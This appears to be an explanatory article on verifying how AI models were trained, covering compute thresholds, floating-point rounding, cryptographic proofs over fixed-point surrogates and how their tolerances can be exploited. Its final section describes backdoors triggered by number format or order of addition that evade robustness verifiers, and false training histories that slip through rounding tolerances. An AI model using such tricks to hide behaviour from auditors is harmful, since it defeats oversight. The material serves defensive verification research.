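# Proving What the Accelerator Actually Computed: Hardware-Level Verification of AI Training

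## What an auditor wants to know about a training run, and how a GPU does arithmetic

Verifying AI training means giving an outsider evidence about how a developer produced a model. The developer (the trainer) declares a dataset, a procedure and an amount of computation. The outsider (the auditor) wants grounds for believing the declaration beyond the trainer's word. Large models train on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Evidence about a training run is therefore evidence about GPU arithmetic, which has peculiarities that strongly affect how it can be checked.

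### What developers report today

The problem has practical consequences under the European Union's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and puts extra safety duties on its provider, once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions, multiplications and the like). The law's 2026 amendments did not change this threshold, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, following the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

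Providers work out the total themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, and describe two. One counts hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the average share of that peak which the run achieved. The other method counts the work that the model's design requires. For many large language models it comes down to

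C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at about 7.5 × 10²². A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold at roughly 17 trillion tokens. The margin is wide: a provider that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ may really have used 10.4 × 10²⁴ and still be inside it.

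Every input to these formulas comes from the provider. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can request technical documentation on data and computing resources and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines, but the provider writes the documentation too. The AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, has so far worked mainly through technical conversations with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement rests on self-reporting because regulators have no technical means of checking a training run. They add that the same was true of the American executive order that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, until it was revoked in January 2025.

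Hardware-level verification is more useful for showing that the compute count belongs to the right model than for checking the count itself, since a rule with a 30% margin hardly needs a check of every bit. A trainer could honestly document a modest run and then release weights from a much larger one. To rule that out, an auditor has to check that the declared steps turn the starting weights into the released ones, and those steps are arithmetic.

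Others besides regulators want this too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observed that claims about large models rest on trust and reputation, which may not be enough for unfamiliar developers, and still less for rival states that build military systems. Customers who pay a cloud service to train a model worry that it might run fewer steps than they paid for or plant a backdoor, as Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye*. Researchers want to know whether a rival's impressive score came from training on the test questions, one of the cases that Liu and Sharma (2026) consider in *Training Witnesses*.

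A full declaration covers more than the number of operations. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the dataset versions and how the trainer sampled from them, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as batch size, learning rate and random seeds), the type of accelerator with its driver versions, and the logs. A digital signature ties these claims to the released file and shows who made them, but it doesn't show that they are true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the trainer also save the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights. An auditor can then test whether the declared steps lead from one snapshot to the next.

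### One training step

Training repeats the same step, up to millions of times in the largest runs. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the program feeds a batch of tokens through the model's layers. A layer receives a matrix X with one row per token, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get Y = XW, applies a simple nonlinear function to the entries of Y, and passes the result on. At the end of the pass, the program compares the model's predictions with the correct tokens and summarizes the error as one number, the loss.

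The backward pass then computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it already has G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. It computes XᵀG, the gradient for the layer's weights, and GWᵀ, which it passes to the previous layer. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass therefore requires two more of the same size in the backward pass.

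The optimiser update comes last and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses a square root and a division to calculate the change to that weight from them.

The 6 in the Commission's formula is the number of operations each weight takes part in per token. Two are in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and four are in the backward pass. The optimiser adds very little because it runs once per step, however large the batch is. With a million tokens in a batch, a weight takes part in about six million operations during the two passes and perhaps a dozen or two during the update.

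Nearly all the work is therefore general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. An entry of the product of matrices A and B is a dot product, a sum of the form

c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

and in a large model n runs to thousands. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, in a proof of training for a model with 405 billion parameters, these multiply-and-add operations would account for more than 99% of the constraints, the algebraic equations that make up the proof. NVIDIA's GPUs have dedicated units for the job, called tensor cores, which multiply small tiles of two matrices (16 by 16 entries, for example) and add the result to a running total. An auditor who can check GEMM can check almost everything by volume. The remainder still needs a check of its own, since a dishonest trainer could just as well tamper with the optimiser.

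### Floating-point numbers

Computers hold fractional numbers in a kind of scientific notation. The AI Act contains a description of it: according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, such a number is typically "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent" of a fixed base. On GPUs the base is 2. The bits of the number fall into a sign s, an exponent field e and a mantissa m, and its value is

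x = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

The bias is a constant that allows negative exponents without a second sign bit. For an exponent field of k bits, it equals 2^(k−1) − 1. The 1 in front of the mantissa is not stored, because a binary number in scientific notation always starts with 1. For example, 6.5 is 110.1 in binary, or 1.101 × 2². FP16 has a bias of 15, so the exponent field holds 2 + 15 = 17 (10001 in binary). The mantissa field holds 1010000000.

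Training uses several formats, which divide their bits differently. The layouts below come from Badash and colleagues, and the last column follows from the mantissa length.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
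| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but fewer digits of precision. FP8 has less range and less precision, and takes a quarter of the memory of FP32. A tensor core commonly takes its inputs in one of the shorter formats and keeps the running total in FP32. These differences matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the chip produced, but they don't affect the Commission's count, in which an FP8 operation counts the same as an FP32 one.

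Some bit patterns have special meanings. Subnormal numbers, which lie very close to zero, have a 0 instead of a 1 in front of the mantissa. Other patterns stand for infinity or for "not a number", the result of an operation such as zero divided by zero.

The gaps between neighbouring representable numbers make rounding unavoidable. The usual rule is round to nearest even. The hardware picks the representable number closest to the exact result, and in a tie it picks the one whose last mantissa bit is 0. Truncation needs less hardware and drops the bits that do not fit. In BF16, the next two numbers above 1 are 1.0078125 and 1.015625. An exact result of 1.006 becomes 1.0078125 under round to nearest even and 1 under truncation. A result of 1.00390625 is exactly halfway between 1 and 1.0078125, and the tie rule rounds it down to 1. The next halfway point, 1.01171875, rounds up to 1.015625. Ties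 therefore go up about as often as down. Truncation always rounds towards zero, so in a long sum of positive numbers its errors accumulate and make the total too low.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, fixes the result of each operation. To multiply two numbers, the hardware adds their exponents, subtracts one bias, multiplies the mantissas (with their leading 1s) and rounds. To add two numbers, it shifts the mantissa of the smaller number to the right until the exponents match, adds the mantissas, shifts the sum back into the form 1.m, and rounds. If one number is much smaller than the other, the rounded sum can equal the larger number.

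### Why the order of addition matters

That disappearance breaks the associative law, the school arithmetic rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Badash and colleagues give an FP16 example with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1.

Adding a and b first gives exactly 0, and adding c then gives 1.

Adding b and c first should give −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, and the two nearest are −65504 and −65472. The sum rounds to −65504, which loses the 1, and adding a then gives 0.

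The rounding rule can also change the answer. If an adder truncated the exact sum −65503 towards zero, it would return −65472, and adding a would then give 32. The same three numbers can therefore produce 1, 0 or 32 on adders that are working correctly.

A GEMM in a large model adds up thousands of products for each entry of its output. The order and grouping of those additions, called the accumulation order, depends partly on how the software splits a large multiplication into pieces and partly on the chip. IEEE 754 specifies only the results of single operations, and NVIDIA only partly documents how its tensor cores add, so researchers have had to work out the rules by experiment. The same training step, computed honestly twice, may therefore give results that differ in their last bits. Each step starts from the previous step's results, so small differences can grow over a run.

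Two results are bit-exact if they agree in every bit. A program is deterministic if it returns the same bits each time it runs on the same inputs and hardware. An auditor who runs a deterministic program on a different machine may therefore not get a bit-exact match.

### Commitments and Merkle roots

An auditor first needs to know that the trainer can't change its account of the run later. Cryptographers use commitments to ensure this. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of bits, such that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A trainer can publish the hash of a weight snapshot today and hand over the snapshot next year, and the auditor can then hash the snapshot and compare the two hashes. The trainer can keep the weights secret until it hands them over.

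Checking a single hash requires the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the Merkle root. To reveal a single piece, the trainer supplies the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. For a billion pieces, the path has about 30 hashes. An auditor can therefore ask for one training example or one entry of a matrix while the rest stays hidden.

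A commitment keeps a trainer from changing data undetected, but it doesn't show that the data are real, since a trainer can commit to invented numbers. Changing even one bit of the input also changes the hash completely. If an auditor recomputes a matrix and one entry differs in its last bit, the new hash looks no closer to the published one than the hash of random noise would.

### Proofs, completeness and soundness

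A commitment fixes which data the trainer's claims refer to, but it doesn't show that the trainer computed correctly with them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces correct computation to one equation, Output = Program(Input). With a cryptographic proof, an auditor can verify that equation without running the program.

Such a proof concerns a public statement and usually a private witness, the secret data that make the statement true. For a training step, the statement might be that the trainer knows weights and a data batch that match two published commitments, and that the declared step turns them into weights that match a third. The weights and the batch are the witness. A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it takes far less work than running the computation again. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the witness beyond the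 truth of the statement. A trainer with secret weights needs both properties. Allen and colleagues note that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely succinct.

Any method of checking, cryptographic or not, must be complete, meaning that an honest trainer passes, and sound, meaning that a false claim passes only with small probability. For a trainer who declares a dataset, Choi and colleagues require the auditor to accept a true account with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and to reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible computation the cheater carries out. Both δs should be far below one half. Liu and Sharma require an honest record to pass with probability exactly 1, and the chance that a record with at least k invalid updates passes to stay below a bound that depends on k.

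The gap between 1 − δ₁ and 1 comes from different assumptions about whether the hardware gives repeatable results. Choi and colleagues include a noise term in their definition because they assume that two runs of the same training never end in exactly the same weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the training step always returns the same output for the same input. Perfect completeness depends on that assumption, and a GPU satisfies it only if someone has taken steps to ensure it.

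### Why proofs use finite fields

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field. In the simplest case, the field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and every result is reduced to its remainder on division by p. Nothing is rounded, and the associative law always holds. If p = 1,000,003, the number −65,504 becomes 934,499, because 65,504 + 934,499 = p, which reduces to 0. Then (65,504 + 934,499) + 1 gives 1, and 65,504 + (934,499 + 1) gives 1,000,004, which also reduces to 1.

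Soundness depends on this good behaviour. In many proof systems the prover encodes the whole computation in polynomials, so that a certain equation between polynomials holds everywhere if every step is correct. If a step is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, and in a field two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. The auditor compares the two sides at a random point, so a cheater escapes with probability at most d/p. For a degree of one million and a prime near 2¹²⁸, that is less than one in 10³². The limit of d points holds in any field, but it fails for floating-point numbers because they do not form a field. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call exact, associative arithmetic a structural requirement of these systems rather than a design choice.

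In the FP16 example, a GPU returns 0 if it adds −65504 and 1 first, while field arithmetic gives 1 for the same sum. To handle this mismatch, a prover can prove a fixed-point surrogate, which is a version of the training computation in scaled integers. It can also encode the floating-point rules as field equations, but this takes many more equations.

### Proof or recomputation

An auditor can check a run in two broad ways. In the first, the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof, so the trainer does most of the computation and the data can stay private. In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged this method too slow to be practical for training. In the second, the auditor recomputes the training and compares results, which needs no new mathematics but does need access to the data, the weights and suitable hardware.

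An auditor cannot routinely recompute everything. Choi and colleagues note that a government would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers together spend on training. The auditor can instead make spot checks, choosing steps at random after the trainer has committed to all of them. If a share q of the steps is false, the chance that k independent checks miss every false step is (1 − q)ᵏ. With 1% of the steps false, 300 checks have about a 5% chance of missing them all. If only one step in a million is false, the same 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore better for detecting wholesale substitution than a single poisoned batch.

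Rounding also complicates recomputation, because an honest step fails a bit-exact comparison if the auditor's hardware adds in a different order. The auditor can either reproduce the trainer's arithmetic exactly, which requires detailed knowledge of the chip, or set a tolerance and accept numerical differences within it. A generous tolerance protects an honest trainer but also gives a dishonest one room to alter the results without detection.

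## What a proof about fixed-point arithmetic leaves unproved

Most cryptographic proofs of training certify a fixed-point surrogate, which is the training step rewritten in scaled integers. The surrogate approximates the GPU's computation but rounds in different places and by different rules, so even a valid proof can leave open how the surrogate's weights relate to those the GPU produced.

### How to build a surrogate

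The trainer first chooses a scale, usually a power of two. With a scale of 2¹⁶ (65,536), a real number x becomes the integer nearest to 65,536 × x, so 0.7 becomes 45,875 and 0.3 becomes 19,661. Neighbouring values are 1/65,536 (about 0.000015) apart, whether near zero or near a thousand, whereas the gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow.

Multiplying the two integers gives 901,948,375. The scale has now entered twice, once from each factor, and the trainer has to divide by 65,536 to get back to the original scale. Rounded division does not exist in a finite field. Field division returns an exact inverse: in the field with p = 1,000,003, dividing 1 by 2 gives 500,002, because 2 × 500,002 leaves a remainder of 1. The trainer therefore does the division outside the field and supplies a quotient and a remainder, which must satisfy

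901,948,375 = 65,536 × 13,763 − 23,593

The quotient 13,763 represents 0.210007, where the exact product is 0.21. The equation uses only multiplication and addition, so a proof system can check it. The system must also check that the remainder lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could declare a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 901,948,375, and the equation would still hold. A similar check on the quotient keeps large values from wrapping around the field's modulus.

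In a matrix multiplication, the trainer adds up the products at the double scale and rescales once at the end, so each output entry is rounded only once, however long the sum, and the order of addition does not matter. A GPU may round many times while computing the same entry. Most of these systems verify the sum with the sumcheck protocol. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the protocol reduces a sum over 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random challenge and the trainer answers with a low-degree polynomial. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

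Nonlinear functions need other tools. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the trainer split each double-scaled number into bits and prove that every alleged bit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. The sign bit determines whether ReLU returns 0, and the upper bits, with a correction for rounding, give the rescaled value.

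Proofs usually handle smoother functions with a lookup table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses public tables with 65,536 entries, each pairing an allowed input x with its output φ(x). The auditor picks a random number α, and the trainer proves that every value x + αφ(x) in the computation also occurs in the table. A wrong pair would almost certainly produce a value that is not in the table. If inputs are too precise for the table, the trainer first divides them and drops the remainder, so all inputs with the same quotient get the same output. Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, requires exponentials over a range far too wide for one table. *zkLoRA* therefore splits each input into five digits, looks up one exponential per digit and multiplies the five results, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

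The table entries are rounded integers too. The proof treats the table as the definition of the function. A GPU evaluates the exponential with its own routine, and the proof does not compare that routine with the table.

### What existing systems prove

Sun and colleagues' system, zkDL, proves complete training steps (forward pass, backward pass and update) for a small image classifier. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen, which proves that a committed network came from gradient descent on a committed dataset. Each Kaizen proof covers one iteration and the validity of the previous proof. The final proof therefore stays the same size however long training lasts, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023).

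Proofs for language models have so far concentrated on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, and the model uses W + BA. The system of Liao and colleagues, now called VeriLoRA, proves a single LoRA training step for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) chains LoRA steps into one proof for the whole run and ties it to a committed dataset.

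*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's loss rather than the steps that trained it. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Because the auditor picks the text after the commitment, the trainer cannot tune the model to it. The proof covers neither the backward pass nor the optimiser.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time | Arithmetic |
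|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Complete training steps | 10 million parameters | 0.86 s per step with a batch of 64 | 32-bit integers, scale 2¹⁶ |
| Kaizen | Complete training steps, chained | About 10 million | 15 minutes per step | Finite field |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Integers, tables of 2¹⁶ entries |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA steps, chained | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 s per step | Fixed point, 14 fractional bits by default |
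| zkLLMPoT | Loss of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s for the main operations | Integer copy of the weights |

The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The zkDL figure also depends on proving 1,024 steps together. With a separate proof for each operation, a step takes 49 seconds. Kaizen's 15 minutes is for VGG-11, an image network. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes this as 24 times faster than generic recursive methods. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out that the network was a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original. Xia and colleagues put the overhead of a VeriLoRA step at about a thousand times that of an ordinary step.

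Sun and colleagues prove that zkDL's auditor accepts an honest trainer with probability 1. The theorem assumes that every value fits into a fixed number of bits (the experiments had no overflows) and that the trainer follows the protocol, which includes training in integers. It therefore does not cover a trainer who ran the same network in BF16.

Liao and colleagues bound the chance that a false claim passes by the sum of three terms, one each for sumcheck, the lookups and the commitments. The bound is negligible for a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. It has no term for rounding error because the claim is about integers. A larger field would make the bound smaller without bringing the integers any closer to the GPU's results.

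Akgül and colleagues do build the rounding into the guarantee. Their soundness statement holds "under quantization/approximation tolerances". Each coordinate of an update passes if it lies within

τ = δ + ε

of the prescribed value, where δ is the permitted error of the approximate softmax and ε the error from fixed-point rounding. By default δ is 0.003, about 50 times the spacing of numbers with 14 fractional bits. The paper is candid about the trade-off: tight tolerances make the proof larger, and loose ones weaken the guarantee.

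Fixed point also reduces the prover's work. In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, Ray and El Jazmi (2025) ran provable training inside a virtual machine and chose fixed-point decimals to cut the overhead of floating-point arithmetic. Liang and colleagues give the same reason for working on an integer copy of the weights.

### Ten small updates to one weight

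Take a weight of 1.0 and add 0.001 to it ten times. In exact arithmetic the result is 1.01.

In BF16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1.001, which rounds back to 1. The same happens at every later update of that size, so the weight is still 1 after ten updates and would still be 1 after ten thousand.

With 16 fractional bits, the surrogate's weight starts as 65,536 and each update adds 66 (65.536, rounded). After ten updates it is 66,196, which represents about 1.0101, while the BF16 weight has not changed.

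Large training runs usually prevent lost updates by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32, adding the updates to that copy, and rounding it to BF16 for the matrix multiplications.

| Updates so far | BF16 weight without a master copy | FP32 master copy | BF16 copy used in multiplication | Fixed point, 16 fractional bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.003000 | 1 | 1.003021 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.004000 | 1.0078125 | 1.004028 |
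| 10 | 1 | 1.010000 | 1.0078125 | 1.010071 |

After ten updates, the surrogate differs from the master copy by about 0.00007. This gap is roughly 140 times smaller than the one without a master copy, but a bit-exact comparison still fails. The copy used in the multiplications is further from the surrogate. It stays at 1 for three updates, jumps at the fourth, and doesn't change again until the twelfth, while the surrogate's weight changes at every update. The two versions therefore compute slightly different activations and gradients at almost every step.

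Fixed point is the more accurate format in this example, but it is less accurate near zero. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides by its square root. A gradient of 0.001 has a square of 0.000001, which BF16 stores to within 0.4%. With 14 or 16 fractional bits, the square rounds to 0, leaving a zero where Adam needs a divisor. Akgül and colleagues recommend 20 fractional bits for some larger models to keep Adam stable, which is just enough to store this square as the integer 1. A surrogate and the GPU can therefore each lose values that the other keeps.

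### Why the gap matters more over a whole run

The GPU performs a training step F, while the proof covers a surrogate G. A valid proof shows that w′ = G(w, batch) for committed weights w and w′, but the trainer declared that w′ = F(w, batch). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference in proofs of inference, where a finished model produces an output. They reject it for training, where the proof is meant to show that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place.

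Training also carries differences from one step into the next. Suppose the trainer runs F and G side by side from the same starting weights. After one step the two sets of weights differ by some rounding error, so the next step computes different gradients and adds new rounding error. Whether the gap stays small depends on the training dynamics. The gap levels off if each step shrinks existing differences a little, but if each step enlarges them by 1%, the initial difference is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. A proof of G does not establish which case applies, because F does not appear in it.

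The auditor can stop this growth by restarting the surrogate at every step. The trainer commits to the native weights before and after each step, and the proof applies G to the first set and compares the result with the second, so only one step's worth of error can build up. This comparison needs a tolerance, or an honest trainer will fail it. In the BF16 example without a master copy, an exact check would reject an honest trainer at the first step, because the trainer's weight after one update is 1.0 and G gives about 1.001.

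A tolerance of 0.003 would let that trainer pass, but it would also let through a trainer who never applied the update, because both report a weight of 1.0. No tolerance on this weight alone can separate the two, and only the arithmetic of F explains why one of them is right. A dishonest trainer could also deliberately introduce errors within the tolerance, in the same direction at every step. Later experiments explore this kind of attack.

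I would not read too much into one weight. An auditor sees billions of them, and if a trainer skipped a whole update, it would be detectable in the weights that should have changed by more than the tolerance. Still, the example shows that a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding can hide changes as large as real updates.

### What a refused proof gives away

An honest trainer may be unable to produce a proof, which would make it look guilty. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the same problem in proving that a company's chatbot ran the advertised model. Proofs of integer surrogates fail there for ordinary numerical reasons. Over long texts, the native results drift away from the integer model's, and when two candidate words have almost equal scores, rounding decides which one wins. If the GPU picks one word and the surrogate picks the other, the honest provider has no valid proof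 for the answer it gave.

The customer can see that the proof is missing, and whether it is missing depends on activations that the proof was supposed to hide. Its absence suggests, for instance, that two hidden scores were nearly tied at some point in the answer. Zero knowledge requires that someone without the secrets could imitate everything the customer sees. That person could imitate a valid proof but wouldn't know which requests should end without one. Song argues that any rate of numerical refusals above zero lets an observer tell secrets apart after enough queries. At a rate of one in 10,000, a customer who sends 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and can choose requests that make refusals more likely.

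Song is therefore stricter than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who tolerate the gap for inference. They disagree because their proofs serve different purposes. A surrogate is enough to show that a set of weights can produce roughly a given output, but a service that promises a proof with every native answer must handle cases where the surrogate's answer differs.

The same leak can occur in training if the auditor spot-checks native steps against a surrogate, because which checks fail would depend on the secret weights and data. The auditor usually has less control over the inputs than a chatbot's customer does, and so can learn less from the failures. Widening the tolerance makes failures rarer but leaves more room for cheating. A trainer who commits only to the surrogate's own results avoids these failures, except those caused by overflows.

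### Making the surrogate the real model

That last option, releasing the surrogate's weights as the official model, is also the best reply to the whole objection. If the trainer does this, the proof applies to exactly the model the public gets, and it no longer matters what a floating-point run would have produced.

The loss of quality may be small. Akgül and colleagues found that fine-tuning under their fixed-point approximations gave 2.2% to 3.0% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Using 20 fractional bits instead of 14 reduced the increase only from 2.2% to 2.1% and made proving about 12% slower. These results are for fine-tuning, where most weights stay frozen, and may not carry over to training a large model from scratch.

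Speed is a harder problem. Even if the auditor checks only a few steps, the trainer has to run the surrogate for every step, because each one starts from the previous step's weights. The surrogate in effect becomes the training run, so the trainer might as well skip the floating-point run and train in integers from the beginning.

If a model is trained in integers and nothing overflows, an auditor with different hardware could reproduce the run bit for bit. GPUs can also multiply integers quickly, but Xia and colleagues note that AI hardware is built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The 32-bit integers in zkDL do not fit that hardware directly. Developers would need a narrower format that suits the hardware and still preserves small gradients, and Xia and colleagues list proof-friendly number formats among the field's open problems. None of the systems above has trained a large language model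 from scratch in integers. Integer training is a sound answer in principle, but it would require developers to change how they train, and it does not help with models that already exist.

### Which claims need the real arithmetic

Many claims hold despite the gap, without any change to training. Claims about model quality are the clearest case. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor sets a band of acceptable losses in advance. If the upper limit is 2.30 and the integer copy scores 2.20, a rounding effect of 0.01 cannot change the verdict. An auditor who worries about borderline scores can lower the limit slightly. The auditor still needs a reason to believe that the integer copy is a rounded version of the released weights. Anyone can check this by repeating the rounding if the weights are public, but secret weights require a separate proof.

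Such a result reveals little about how the model was trained. A model trained on forbidden data, or with twice the declared computation, can reach the same loss. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, likewise base their proof on how close a model is to the optimum instead of verifying the whole training process. Such a proof suits a customer who only wants a well-trained model, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to know how the model was trained.

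Some claims about data don't involve rounding. Merkle proofs show exactly whether an example belongs to a committed dataset, and counts of examples are exact too. Akgül and colleagues simulate a rule that at most 5% of the items in each pass through the data may be medical, and their proof enforces it with whole-number counters. But the claim that these examples, and no others, produced the released weights does involve rounding, because it depends on the arithmetic of every update.

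The same split applies to computation. Rounding doesn't change the number of operations, but it makes it harder to link that number to the released model. If the released weights came from the GPU and the proof ends in the surrogate's weights, the auditor has verified the training of a model that nobody released. The auditor can accept the two as the same model if their weights are close enough, but the threshold must be tight enough to rule out a second, undeclared stage of training that moved the weights only a little.

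A proof about a fixed-point surrogate cannot verify claims about the arithmetic itself. A customer who pays for training in BF16 may suspect that the provider used FP8 to save money, but a proof in scaled integers would look the same for either format. The requirement is almost as strict for an auditor who wants to rule out a single undeclared batch. One batch can shift many weights by less than the difference between F and G, so the proof has to follow the GPU's own rounding.

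## Attack experiments: when the checked arithmetic differs from the arithmetic that runs

Researchers have tested whether a cheater could exploit differences as small as the last few bits. The first tests were on trained networks and used proofs that assume real-number arithmetic. Other researchers attacked training records directly, through the tolerance that auditors allow for rounding.

### Certified networks that fail when they run

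An image classifier is robust around a picture if no small change to the pixels alters its answer. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove this for every change up to a chosen size. These verifiers usually treat the network as if it computed with real numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this can make their proofs false.

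One experiment used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The researchers took 32 test images from each collection and darkened each image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched for a permitted change to the pixels that altered the network's answer on a real machine. They repeated the search with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, which are mathematically equivalent but round differently. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and one fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes.

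The darkening put every image at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so 82 in 320 is not the failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. To defeat it, Jia and Rinard had to build a network with two scores only about 10⁻⁷ apart, which produced failures on all five implementations. They note that whoever builds the network can scale up its outputs until the rounding error is as large as a normal score. A safety margin that works against accidental rounding can therefore fail if the network's designer is hostile, and in a training audit the designer is the trainer.

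Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) generalize this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by distinguishing the theoretical model, which is the network as a function on real numbers, from the deployed model, which is what a particular environment computes with its number format, hardware and order of addition. A verifier can be right about every theoretical model and wrong about deployed ones, and they prove that this happens even for a plain sum. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound and rounds both outwards, so the bounds always contain the real-number sum. They also contain the deployed sum if the verifier uses the same order of addition, number format and rounding as the deployment. With a different order, the deployed sum falls outside the bounds for some inputs.

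The experiments used an MNIST classifier with hidden backdoors triggered by the computing environment rather than the input image. The trigger can be as simple as the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In FP32 the result is 0, because the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2 and the added 1 is lost to rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1, so a network that contains this sum can behave differently in the two formats. The results of other sums depend on the order of addition.

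The classifier got 98.11% of test images right with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments (two software libraries, CPU or GPU, one image at a time or ten). They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on all the networks.

| Network | Trigger | Where the backdoor became active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
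|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Number format | In the targeted format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Order of addition | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Order of addition | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | Order of addition | None of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

Order1 is the most informative for an auditor. With PyTorch on a GPU, it failed when it processed one image at a time but worked normally with ten at a time, even though the weights, chip and library were the same.

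The Order3 result is weaker, since the verifiers missed a backdoor that never became active. Szász and colleagues count it as a failure because nobody can list every order of addition that a complex system might use. That standard is reasonable for a certificate meant to hold in every environment, but too strict for an auditor who knows the environment. The researchers themselves expect practical verifiers will have to assume a deterministic environment and follow its exact order, precision and rounding.

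These experiments concern inference by small classifiers, but they weaken the case for one of the safer uses of a fixed-point proof. An auditor who accepts a model because its integer copy has a low loss assumes that rounding can change the loss only slightly. That is plausible if nobody designed the model to amplify rounding, but a hostile trainer could in principle hide a trigger that stays inactive in the integer copy and becomes active on the GPU. Running the network itself in quantised or fixed-point arithmetic, a remedy both papers mention, would prevent this attack.

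### How a tolerance lets in a false history

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an audit by recomputation under the name proof-of-learning. The trainer logs weight snapshots with the data and settings used between them. The auditor repeats the steps from one snapshot to the next and accepts them if

‖W′ − W‖ < δ

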